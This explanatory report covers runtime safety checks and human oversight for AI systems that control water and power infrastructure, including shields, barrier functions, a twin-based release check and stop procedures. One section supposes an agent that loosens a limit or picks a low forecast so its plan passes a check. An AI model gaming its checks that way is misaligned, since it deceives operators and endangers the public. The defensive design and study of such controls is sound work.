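If the model of the infrastructure is accurate and the program finishes in time, any solution it finds will respect the physical limits. Sometimes no solution satisfies all the limits. If an AI both writes the problem and solves it, nothing outside the AI enforces them.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one. The untrusted controller, which could be an AI, normally runs the equipment because it performs better. A decision module checks each action it proposes and hands control to the trusted controller if the action could be unsafe. In the traditional version, the trusted controller then keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues credit the original design to Sha and colleagues and add a way to retrain the AI and return control to it.

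The decision module has to switch while the trusted controller can still keep the system safe. At the pumping station, the trusted controller could be the ordinary level switch that starts the pumps. During a peak, the tank loses 0.01 feet a minute even with the pumps running, so with *r* minutes of the peak left, the lowest recoverable depth is:

*recoverable depth = 22 + 0.01r*

With 100 minutes left, this is 23 feet. At 22.8 feet, the fire reserve is still intact, but it would be too late to switch, because the tank would fall to 21.8 feet even if the pumps started at once.

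Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, show how to calculate the switching point for a more complicated system. They use a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in unsafe states. Wherever *h* is positive, the trusted controller can take over and keep the system safe. For each action *u* that the AI proposes, the decision module predicts *h* one time step ahead, written *ĥ*, and subtracts *λ*, the largest error the prediction could have. The rule is:

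*switch if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or if x is outside A(u)*

*A(u)* is the set of states from which one step cannot take the system outside the range where the error bound holds. If the model is correct and the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule provably keeps it safe. Control returns to the AI when *h* is large enough to stay positive for several more steps at its current rate of change.

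Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, an upper limit of 494.4 volts. When a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, the module switched to the trusted controller at 492.1 volts on average, about three time steps (9 milliseconds) before the limit. Switching so late leaves the AI in control for most of the safe range. In one set-up, a trained neural network reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, while the trusted controller took 102.3. The network never triggered a switch in those performance tests. The tests did not cover a battery that changes between charging and discharging partway through.

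Proving that the trusted backup controller is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with runtime checks, so that even the backup can be a neural network. A utility with an old, well-understood pump switch would probably trust the switch more.

### Shields on learned controllers

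A shield works out in advance which actions could make a later failure unavoidable, then blocks them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

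The shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none out, filling the tank. At the bottom, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve could cost it 3 litres before it could open again. Nobody had to choose 93 or 4. An algorithm derived both from the rules:

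1. It translates the rules into a set of allowed and forbidden states, including how long the valve has been in its current position.
2. It combines them with a simplified model of everything the water might do. For this tank, the result has 602 states.
3. It treats the problem as a game in which the shield chooses the valve position and the environment chooses the worst possible flows.
4. Working backwards from the forbidden states, it removes every state from which the environment could force a failure.
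5. During operation, the shield allows only actions that lead to one of the remaining states, whatever the environment does next.

The shield can give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the AI choose and replace any unsafe choice. Replacement works even with an AI that has finished training. But an AI that trains behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the absence of accidents does not justify removing the shield later.

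Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks an action only when necessary, and building it doesn't require knowing how the AI works. The proof holds only if the simplified model includes everything the real system can do. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, a flow the model leaves out, the tank could overflow. Large systems are also hard to model in this detail. Ten connected tanks with 100 possible levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, so a shield for a whole water network would need a much coarser model.

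### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as depth or voltage. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a chosen set of safe states. Engineers describe that set with a function *h* that is zero at its edge and positive inside. They then require that *h* never fall faster than a rate proportional to its own value:

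*rate of change of h ≥ −αh*

The system may approach the edge quickly while it is far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. The number *α* sets how quickly it may approach. A filter enforces the condition by making the smallest possible change to the AI's action. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form:

*minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)*

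Here *u_AI* is the action the AI proposes, *f* describes how the system changes without control, and *B* describes the effect of the control. The left side of the inequality is the rate of change of *h*.

Suppose the pumping station has variable-speed pumps that can deliver any flow *p* up to 200 gallons a minute. A suitable function is the tank's depth minus its recoverable depth:

*h = depth − 22 − 0.01r*

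At peak demand, *h* changes by (*p* − 200) ÷ 10,000 feet a minute. If *α* is 0.01 per minute, the condition becomes:

*p ≥ 200 − 100h*

At 24 feet with 100 minutes of the peak left, *h* is 1, so the pumps must deliver at least 100 gallons a minute. The filter raises an AI command of 0 to 100 and leaves a command of 150 unchanged. At 23.25 feet the minimum rises to 175, and at 23 feet the pumps must run at full power.

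A simpler function, *h = depth − 22*, would not work because at 22 feet during a peak, it would require 300 gallons a minute from pumps that can deliver only 200. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of conflict between safety and equipment limits, and derive tests that show where a filter will always have a solution.

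The filter can also intervene earlier or later. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a setting *s* limits how much of the remaining margin the system may lose in one step. With *s* = 0.1, a 2-foot margin can shrink to no less than 1.8 feet in one step. With *s* = 1, the filter intervenes only if the next step would leave the safe set.

Disturbances weaken the safety guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system stays within a larger, relaxed version of the safe set, so engineers have to set the bound some distance inside the real limit. A filter can also prevent the AI from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filtered system can settle at an unwanted resting point or circle endlessly, even if the original controller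 would have reached its goal.

The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | Any solution meets every limit in the model | Accurate model, a solution exists, enough time to find it | Export limits for solar panels |
| Simplex | The system stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state | Reliable backup controller, known bound on prediction error | Voltage control with an older controller as backup |
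| Shield | No rule broken, and no action blocked without need | Model covers everything the environment can do | Valves and switches with few positions |
| Control barrier function | The system stays in the safe set, with the smallest change to each action | Suitable function, accurate model, strong enough equipment | Pump flow, battery output |

A utility could combine several of these methods, for example by using an optimisation program to plan the day's pumping, a barrier function to adjust the flow each minute, and a level switch to take over if either failed. But all three could fail together if they relied on the same faulty depth sensor.

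### TwinGridShield and the effect of a wrong model

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured how much a release check suffers when its model is wrong. The check sits between an AI agent and a simulated grid with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines. The agent can propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting some load or doing nothing. The check tries each proposal on a digital twin and compares the predicted state with a safe set, *S*, which has four conditions:

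- The grid stays connected, and the power-flow equations have a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating, the most power it can safely carry.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- Load shedding stays within one limit for the whole grid and another for critical users.

If *x* is the current state, *a* the proposed action and *f̂(x, a)* the twin's prediction, the release rule is:

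*G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0*

The check releases the command only if *G* = 1. Otherwise it takes no action on the grid, lists the broken limits and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller. It also records the decision in a chained log.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set, given three assumptions: every command passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set limits. Engineers can make the first two true by controlling access to the equipment, but the third is never quite true of a real grid.

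In the main experiment, a program simulated an AI agent under attack by choosing an unsafe command with a set probability of 84%, which produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. Carrying out commands directly let all 421 through, as did checking only their format. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through and blocked no safe commands. These figures compare the checks and do not measure how often a real language model would propose an unsafe command.

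Another 500 trials simulated ordinary conditions, with far fewer unsafe proposals. Across all 1,000 trials, TwinGridShield blocked 461 commands. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have split the grid and 65 would have shed too much load. An operator who knows why a command was blocked can look for another way to do the job.

The zero shows only that the software follows its own rule, because Rafy used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe and to check them. A second experiment therefore changed the simulated grid but kept the check's model the same. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the check released in that experiment.

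| Size of error | Each load differs randomly, by up to this much | Every line's true rating is this much below the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads do less harm because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The errors in the ratings are all too high. Suppose the twin predicts that a command will put 92 MW on a line that the model rates at 100 MW. The check, working as designed, releases the command. If the line's true rating is 80 MW, the command overloads it by 15% (92 ÷ 80 = 1.15).

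Real ratings contain errors. NERC's *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010) warned North American utilities that differences between the design of transmission lines and their condition in the field could be "both significant and widespread". Lynch's *Lessons Learned with NERC Work Roundtable Discussion* (2013) reports that utilities then assessed about 4,300 high-priority circuits and found about 5,100 discrepancies. These counts do not show how much the discrepancies changed the ratings, and a 20% error on every line at once is a severe test.

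Weather also affects how much power a line can carry, with less capacity on hot days. According to the US energy regulator, FERC, many line ratings assume bad conditions, such as a hot summer day, and change only when someone replaces equipment or revises the assumptions. Its rule, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings*, says these ratings can be too low or too high. FERC required ratings that adjust to air temperature by July 2025, but Electrical Contractor's *Looking Beyond Worst-Case Scenarios* reports that grid operators have adopted them later than that. Any check that uses the old ratings is most likely to let a dangerous command through during extreme heat, when demand may also be high.

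The study also covers only one command at a time on a small grid, with ratings that Rafy assigned for the experiment. Its simplified power-flow model leaves out voltage, and the experiments did not test failures that spread from line to line.

### What a safety margin costs

A margin can compensate for an inaccurate model. If the true flow could be a fraction *e* above the prediction, and the true rating a fraction *r* below the model, the check should require:

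*predicted flow × (1 + e) ≤ modelled rating × (1 − r)*

With *e* = 5%, *r* = 20% and a modelled rating of 100 MW, the highest predicted flow the check can accept is 80 ÷ 1.05, or about 76 MW, so it would refuse the 92 MW command. But if the rating really is 100 MW and the prediction is accurate, the margin leaves about 24 MW unused. To relieve an overload elsewhere, the operator might then have to run a more expensive generator or shed load.

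A smaller margin can seem sufficient when it is not. Cutting the modelled rating by 10% would also have stopped the 92 MW command, but it would have allowed an 88 MW command, which overloads an 80 MW line by 10%.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas tested the effect of safety margins on a simulated local grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. When solar owners ask to export more power, a check predicts whether the voltage will stay below its upper limit. With accurate data and no margin, the check rejected 3% of safe requests and approved 3% of unsafe ones. With a margin of 0.5%, it rejected 51% of safe requests, and with a margin of 1%, it rejected all of them.

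Every safe request in that experiment was designed to come within 1% of the limit, so a grid with plenty of spare capacity would lose far less. The result still matters for AI coordinators because much of their value comes from using capacity close to a limit. Google accepted smaller savings when it confined its cooling AI to a narrow range, and a city would face a similar choice.

Better data can reduce the margin a check needs. If a survey of the 100 MW line showed that its rating was at most 5% too high, *r* would fall from 20% to 5%, and the check could accept about 90 MW instead of 76. However, if the AI and the check use the same badly wrong reading, the AI can propose an unsafe action and the check can approve it, so the check also needs measurements from an independent source.

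### Harms the checks cannot see

A check can enforce only the limits that people have written down. Suppose an AI runs the pumps in short bursts to follow electricity prices. It keeps the water depth above 22 feet and starts the pumps no more than six times an hour, so every check passes. But short bursts may not mix the water well. In its manual, the Washington State Department of Health recommends longer filling cycles because they promote mixing, and warns that stagnant water can lose its chlorine and allow microbes to grow.

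Improving the depth sensor or the twin would not reveal this harm, because neither measures water quality. The utility would have to add a limit, such as a minimum chlorine level, and a sensor to go with it. Another possible limit, from the manual, is a complete change of the tank's water at least every three to five days. People who have run the tank for years probably know of such needs, though they may never have written them down. Running the AI in shadow mode would let them look for plans that pass every check but still seem wrong.

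A plan can also cause harm partway through, even if the grid is safe before and after it. A plan to reroute power might open one line and later close another, so that every flow is within its rating at the end but a third line is overloaded in between. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes this among eight ways AI agents could fail in energy systems. The check therefore has to examine each step in order, including the state the grid would remain in if the next step failed.

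Conditions can also change after the check has released an action. If one of two pumps breaks down during an approved pause, the prediction behind the approval no longer holds. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with simulated robots. When conditions drifted during a task, checks made only beforehand let every unsafe action continue. Monitoring during the task reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued to 22.2%. A water utility could repeat its depth prediction every minute with live readings and start the pumps as soon as the predicted depth fell below the bound.

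### When the AI can redefine the problem

Engineers set the limits in an ordinary optimisation program, but an agent that writes the problem itself could also change them. Zhang and colleagues see a particular danger when the original problem has no solution, because the agent may relax a limit to get one. A check that uses the agent's version of the problem would not detect the change.

Suppose demand on the 100 MW feeder described earlier will reach 106 MW. The buses have to leave early, so they cannot defer any of their demand, and the other services can defer only 4 MW. That leaves 102 MW, so no plan meets the limit. An agent told to find a workable plan changes the limit to 102 MW and submits a plan that meets it. The plan passes a check that reads the limit from the agent's file. The same plan from a conventional controller would fail, because the controller could not have changed the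 limit.

Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies. First, people would authorise the kinds of problem an agent may set, including which limits it may relax and by how much. Second, software outside the agent would check the problem rather than the resulting action, because an agent that oversteps its authority does so when it sets the problem. Their paper presents a framework without experiments, so neither remedy has test results yet.

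A simpler protection is to store the limits where the agent cannot write to them and have the check read them from there. This would catch the change to 102 MW, but an agent might loosen a limit without changing its number. It could choose a demand forecast that is too low, or a twin in which the pumps are more powerful than the real ones. The check therefore also needs its own approved forecast and twin.

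The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that no solution exists. For the feeder, it could tell the operator that every available plan is 2 MW over the limit and list the remaining options, such as delaying some buses or shedding 2 MW of load. If the equipment can safely carry 102 MW for half an hour, engineers could approve a time-limited exception in advance.

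## Human supervision, stopping the AI and running without it

An operator has to take over when an AI coordinator reports that no plan meets the limits, or when a runtime check blocks its command. The operator may also have to take over without either signal, because the AI and the check can both miss a fault. Taking over protects the service only if the operator notices in time and has something safe to switch to.

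### The six steps of a takeover

Each step of a takeover uses up time:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand what it is.
3. Decide what to do.
4. Stop the AI, including any work it has already set in motion.
5. Move to a fallback mode, a tested way of running the service without the AI.
6. Restore normal service.

The first five steps must be finished before the damage becomes unavoidable. Suppose the depth sensor at the pumping station sticks at 24 feet while the pumps are off, with 100 minutes of peak demand left. The AI and the local level switch both use this sensor, so neither starts the pumps. As in the Simplex example, the lowest recoverable depth is 23 feet, which leaves a margin of 1 foot. The water level in the tank falls by 0.03 feet a minute, and the lowest recoverable depth falls by 0.01 feet a minute as the end of the peak approaches. The margin therefore shrinks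 by 0.02 feet a minute and runs out after 50 minutes.

If a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to the station and start the pumps by hand, 30 minutes remain for the first four steps. That is enough for an alert operator, but not for one who learns of the problem from customers an hour later.

Other services allow less time. If a traffic signal sticks on red and ten cars a minute arrive behind it, each taking up 25 feet, the queue fills a 500-foot block in two minutes and starts to obstruct the next junction. Power grids can fail faster. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The collapse shows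 how fast grids can fail, but it is not evidence about AI.

| Event | Time available or taken |
|---|---|
| Stuck sensor at the pumping station, until the fire reserve is no longer safe | 50 minutes |
| Signal stuck on red, until the queue fills the block | 2 minutes |
| 2003 North American blackout, from the line failure that triggered the cascade | About 7 minutes |
| 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal | Less than 90 seconds |
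| Simulated microgrid described earlier, from the switch to the backup controller until the voltage limit | 9 milliseconds |

For the fastest events, people have to decide beforehand how automatic protection will respond. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI should have more autonomy over infrastructure only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take back control in time. Restoring service takes much longer than losing it. After the 2025 blackout, parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power, and Portugal up to 12.

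### The failed alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. It did not involve AI, but the official investigation shows almost minute by minute what happens when operators rely on automation that has stopped working without alerting them.

At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the control system had no alarm for this failure. It was still collecting valid data, so the operators could have checked the grid by scanning their screens, but they didn't know they needed to.

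A neighbouring utility called FirstEnergy at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. The pens on several paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room had been drawing flat lines, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

When the main alarm server broke down at 2:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup computer, which broke down 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds then took as long as 59 seconds. By 3:08, IT staff had restarted the main server and confirmed that its programs were running. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not ask the operators about them.

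Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. At 3:42, an operator told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." By this timeline, operators took 88 minutes to notice the fault in the alarm software, while NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that more than 90 minutes passed before they suspected it.

The staff had 24 minutes left before the blackout began to spread. They discussed fully restarting the control system, which would have repaired the alarms, but decided against it because a restart would have left them with even less information while the grid was in trouble. At about 3:45, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The company never declared an emergency. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within seven minutes the blackout had spread across the region and shut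 down more than 500 generating units.

FirstEnergy had the authority to cut off customers to reduce the load on the lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that Silverstein, one of the investigators, said disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio would have kept the problem local. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to act after the first line failed, though they would not have kept the first three lines from hitting trees.

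A utility can shorten the first step with a heartbeat signal. The alarm software sends a test message every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if two messages in a row fail to arrive. Operators would then learn of a stalled program within about three minutes. An AI coordinator also needs a heartbeat, although the signal shows only that the AI is running, not that it is making good decisions.

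### Do people catch automated errors?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but also takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. This summary of her argument comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026).

Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, raised a similar concern about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies produce evidence that their form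 of oversight works and submit it to public review. The critique concerns government decision-making, but the demand for evidence also applies to control rooms.

In a recent programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They seldom realized they had missed it, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained.

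The researchers also traced where supervision broke down:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Code contained a hidden fault | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults in another way, such as by reading and editing the code. The biggest drop came when people made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. An operator who asks an AI coordinator whether its pumping plan is safe makes the same mistake. Comparing the depth sensor with a second gauge would be more useful.

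Professionals also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, as a long record of good decisions would in a control room. However, 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than any utility would tolerate.

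Evidence from control rooms is more favourable. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly engineering students, on a simulated chemical plant and analysed results from 87. In the two simpler emergencies, people with an AI assistant reacted and recovered faster than those with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest emergency, when alarms flooded in, the assistant's only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. The paper describes no trials in which the assistant gave wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether operators would catch its errors.

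### Can better supervision solve the problem?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from poor conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports them. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated advice), and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The radiologists are a serious counterexample, but each remedy the defenders propose is still worth testing.

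Training seems to help, particularly in the work itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For a water utility, this suggests teaching operators how tanks and pumps behave before teaching them how to use the AI.

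The effect of a reminder may not last. Right after a task in which the agent visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. If one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, though this figure comes from just six people and is only suggestive. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes did little at first in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment in which people classified images made of dark and light cells. On the images where the AI was wrong, people made errors 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether the bias persisted. Error rates there were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

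Better displays have also had mixed results. In the alarm flood that Amazu and colleagues simulated, filtering out less important alarms reduced the error rate, although people with unfiltered alarms set the cooling more accurately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. A control-room screen should therefore make rejecting a proposal as quick as accepting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, and requiring a reason whether they agree or disagree. But Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for three months, and found that interface design could support only some characteristics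 of the work.

One reason to require fewer approvals is that an operator may not have time to review every proposal properly. Suppose an AI coordinator proposes one change an hour at each of 20 pumping stations. An operator on an eight-hour shift would receive 160 proposals. At five minutes each, reviewing them properly would take more than 13 hours. If software handled the routine 90% and referred the rest, the operator's 16 reviews would take 80 minutes.

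This would give the operator time to think but leave the software to catch any faults in the other 144 proposals. If the AI were nearly always right, the operator might also stop looking closely at the 16. Even if the operator could catch 57% of faults across all 160 proposals, the best rate in the coding experiment, about two faulty proposals would still get through every three shifts if one in 100 were faulty.

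Supervision can therefore add protection, but a physical limit should not depend on it. A utility could test its operators by occasionally planting a faulty proposal on a training copy of the system that has no connection to the pumps. It should include good proposals too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that effective oversight also means relying on the AI when it works well, because a mistaken override creates its own risk.

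### Why switching the AI off is not always safe

Some equipment needs continuous control, and stopping its control software may leave it in a dangerous state. A battery might keep discharging, or a pump might stay off. Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco blocked emergency vehicles. An AI coordinator that shut down during a power shortage could leave three services to recover their demand at once. FirstEnergy's staff faced a similar trade-off when they decided against restarting their control system.

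Stopping the AI program may also leave its work running. Suppose an operator shuts down the planning agent at the water utility at 5 p.m. By then, the agent has already:

- queued a command to switch the pumps off at 5:30;
- asked a second agent to lower the pump start levels at two other stations;
- raised this station's pump start level to 24.5 feet.

Shutting down the planner cancels none of this. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column from November 2026, states the requirement in its title. To meet it, the utility needs a stop procedure outside the AI, which could work in this order:

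1. The runtime check refuses every new command from the planner and from any agent working on its behalf.
2. The system cancels queued commands and withdraws the permissions that the planner passed on.
3. Software lists every setpoint the AI has changed, with its previous value.
4. An operator restores each setpoint or chooses a safer one.
5. The system reads the settings back from the equipment and confirms them.

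Blocking commands comes first because a queued command could otherwise undo a restored setpoint. An operator has to review the setpoints because the old values may no longer be suitable. For example, returning a pump start level to its morning value could delay pumping on a hot evening.

"Stop" can also mean different things in different software. Hitachi's *JP1 Version 13 JP1/Automatic Operation Administration Guide*, a manual for an IT automation product, explains that a running task normally stops only after its current step finishes. A task waiting for a person's response stops without it. Finishing a step can also be safer for physical equipment, since closing a valve abruptly can send a pressure surge through a pipe. But if the step takes 20 minutes, the operator needs to know that before pressing the stop button.

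The stop command itself may fail. Tsipursky (2026), who also wrote the water column, argues in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that broadband network operators should test for this failure first and cap what an agent can do before a person signs off. At the pumping station, a local timer could provide some protection. If the controller received no valid message from the runtime check for two minutes, it would ignore the AI's settings and return to its own level switch.

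The cap on what the AI may do should also allow for the 20 minutes a crew would need to reach the pumps if both the stop command and the timer failed. During the peak, with the pumps off, the tank's margin above its recoverable depth would shrink by 0.02 feet per minute, or 0.4 feet in that time. A check that kept the margin at or above 0.4 feet would give the crew time to arrive.

### What runs the service after the AI stops

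The simplest fallback is to hold the equipment at the AI's last setting. A utility can also return to a fixed schedule, switch to simpler automation or operate the equipment manually. The table compares these four options for three kinds of equipment. The battery is a hypothetical 10 MWh unit.

| Fallback | Pumping station | Traffic signal | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last setting | Safe for a few minutes; pumps left off at peak demand drain the tank from 24 to 22 feet in 67 minutes | Unusable, because one road would keep its green light | Discharging at 5 MW, it is empty within two hours |
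| Fixed schedule | Works on an ordinary day | Works, with longer queues when traffic is unusual | May discharge at the wrong time during an emergency |
| Simpler automation | Level switch starts the pumps when the water is low | Sensors extend the green light for waiting cars | Local controller responds to grid frequency |
| Manual operation | A crew reads a gauge and runs the pumps | Police direct traffic at a few junctions | An operator sets the output |

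A fixed schedule fails more gradually than a frozen setting. A schedule that pumps 216,000 gallons a day meets ordinary demand. If demand is 10% higher for a day, the tank loses 21,600 gallons and its level falls by about 2.2 feet, which is enough to take it from 24 feet into the fire reserve.

For most faults at the pumping station, the level switch is the best first choice. It responds to demand and needs no staff, though it gives up the AI's energy savings. It would not help with the stuck sensor, because it relies on the same sensor's reading. A second sensor, wired separately to the switch, would remove that weakness. FirstEnergy's backup server had a similar weakness and failed when it inherited the original fault.

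Manual operation has a similar weakness if people rely on the same false readings. In *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen*, Roxey stresses the difference between a dead screen and a false one. Operators who see a dead screen know it is useless and will slow down, inspect the plant or call someone, but they have no reason to doubt a false reading. Roxey argues that manual backup procedures are written for a dead screen. A better procedure would begin by comparing the control-room display with a gauge on the tank itself.

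### How to test a fallback

A fallback can seem adequate when planned but fail when staff need it. ABB's *From Compliance To Resilience*, an equipment vendor's account, describes a plant that lost its control computers in a cyberattack. The plant aimed to recover within 24 hours, but its spare computers would take days to configure, and its latest offline backup was three months old. Spares already set up to take over could have cut the delay to hours.

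A drill should time each step of the takeover, from the first sign of trouble to the return of normal service. At the pumping station, staff could switch off the AI on a mild day, confirm that the level switch takes over and send a crew to run the pumps by hand. They could then compare the total time with the 50 minutes available in the stuck-sensor example. If the drill takes 45 minutes at noon on a weekday, with everyone expecting it, that suggests a real takeover would take more than 50.

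Operators should rehearse more dangerous faults in a simulator, where trainers can freeze a sensor reading, block the stop command or make the backup fail as well, without telling them which fault to expect. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. They also kept separate handwritten logs, and the company had no systematic briefing at shift changes, so few of the day's clues reached everyone. Drills should therefore train whole shifts together, including the IT staff, rather than one operator at a time.

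Staff also have to test that the service has returned. FirstEnergy's IT team confirmed that its programs were running, but a test alarm would have shown that the operators could not receive alarms. After restarting an AI coordinator, a utility could send a harmless setpoint change through the whole system and check that the right value reaches the pump controller.

#### Running the AI without letting it act

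Before the AI first takes control, and again after a serious fault, the utility can run it in shadow mode, logging its proposals without carrying them out. Operators should record their own decisions before they see the proposals, so that the proposals do not influence them and the utility can compare the two fairly.

A short trial will miss most rare events. If a certain emergency happens once a year on average, at random, the chance that it occurs during a 90-day trial is:

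*1 − e^(−90/365) = 22%*

The utility can fill part of this gap by replaying data from past fires, pipe bursts and heatwaves. Neither method fully shows what the AI would do in control, because its proposals never change the water level it sees next. If the AI proposed delaying a pump by 20 minutes, it might respond badly to the resulting lower water level in the tank, but the log would contain only the level resulting from the operators' decisions. The utility would then need to run a limited live trial, with the level switch ready to take over.

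Shadow running can also work in reverse, with software logging what the level switch would have done while the AI controls the pumps. If the switch's logged actions begin to differ greatly from the AI's, perhaps because the utility has added homes or changed a pump, engineers know to retest the fallback.

### Keeping enough skill and staff to take over

People lose practice when AI does the routine work. One of the 12 participants Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." That is one person's impression, and there is little published evidence on how quickly operators of AI-run water or power systems lose their skills. Still, waiting for an emergency to find out would be risky.

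Regular hours of hand operation are the most direct protection. If a utility has 15 operators and each runs a group of stations without the AI for four hours a month, that adds up to 60 hours a month, spread over different stations. The utility would probably lose some energy savings during those hours. It should schedule some of them at busy times, because operators learn little about handling a summer peak from running pumps on a quiet night. How long operators take in drills could show whether four hours is enough.

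Practice does not help if there are too few people. Suppose one operator can run four stations by hand. The utility's 20 stations then need five operators on duty at all times, or 5 × 168 = 840 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 21 people, without allowing for holidays and illness. If the utility relied on the AI and cut its staff to nine, they could work 360 hours a week, enough to keep two on duty and run eight stations. Twelve-hour shifts every day would double the number on duty to four, but people cannot keep that up for long.

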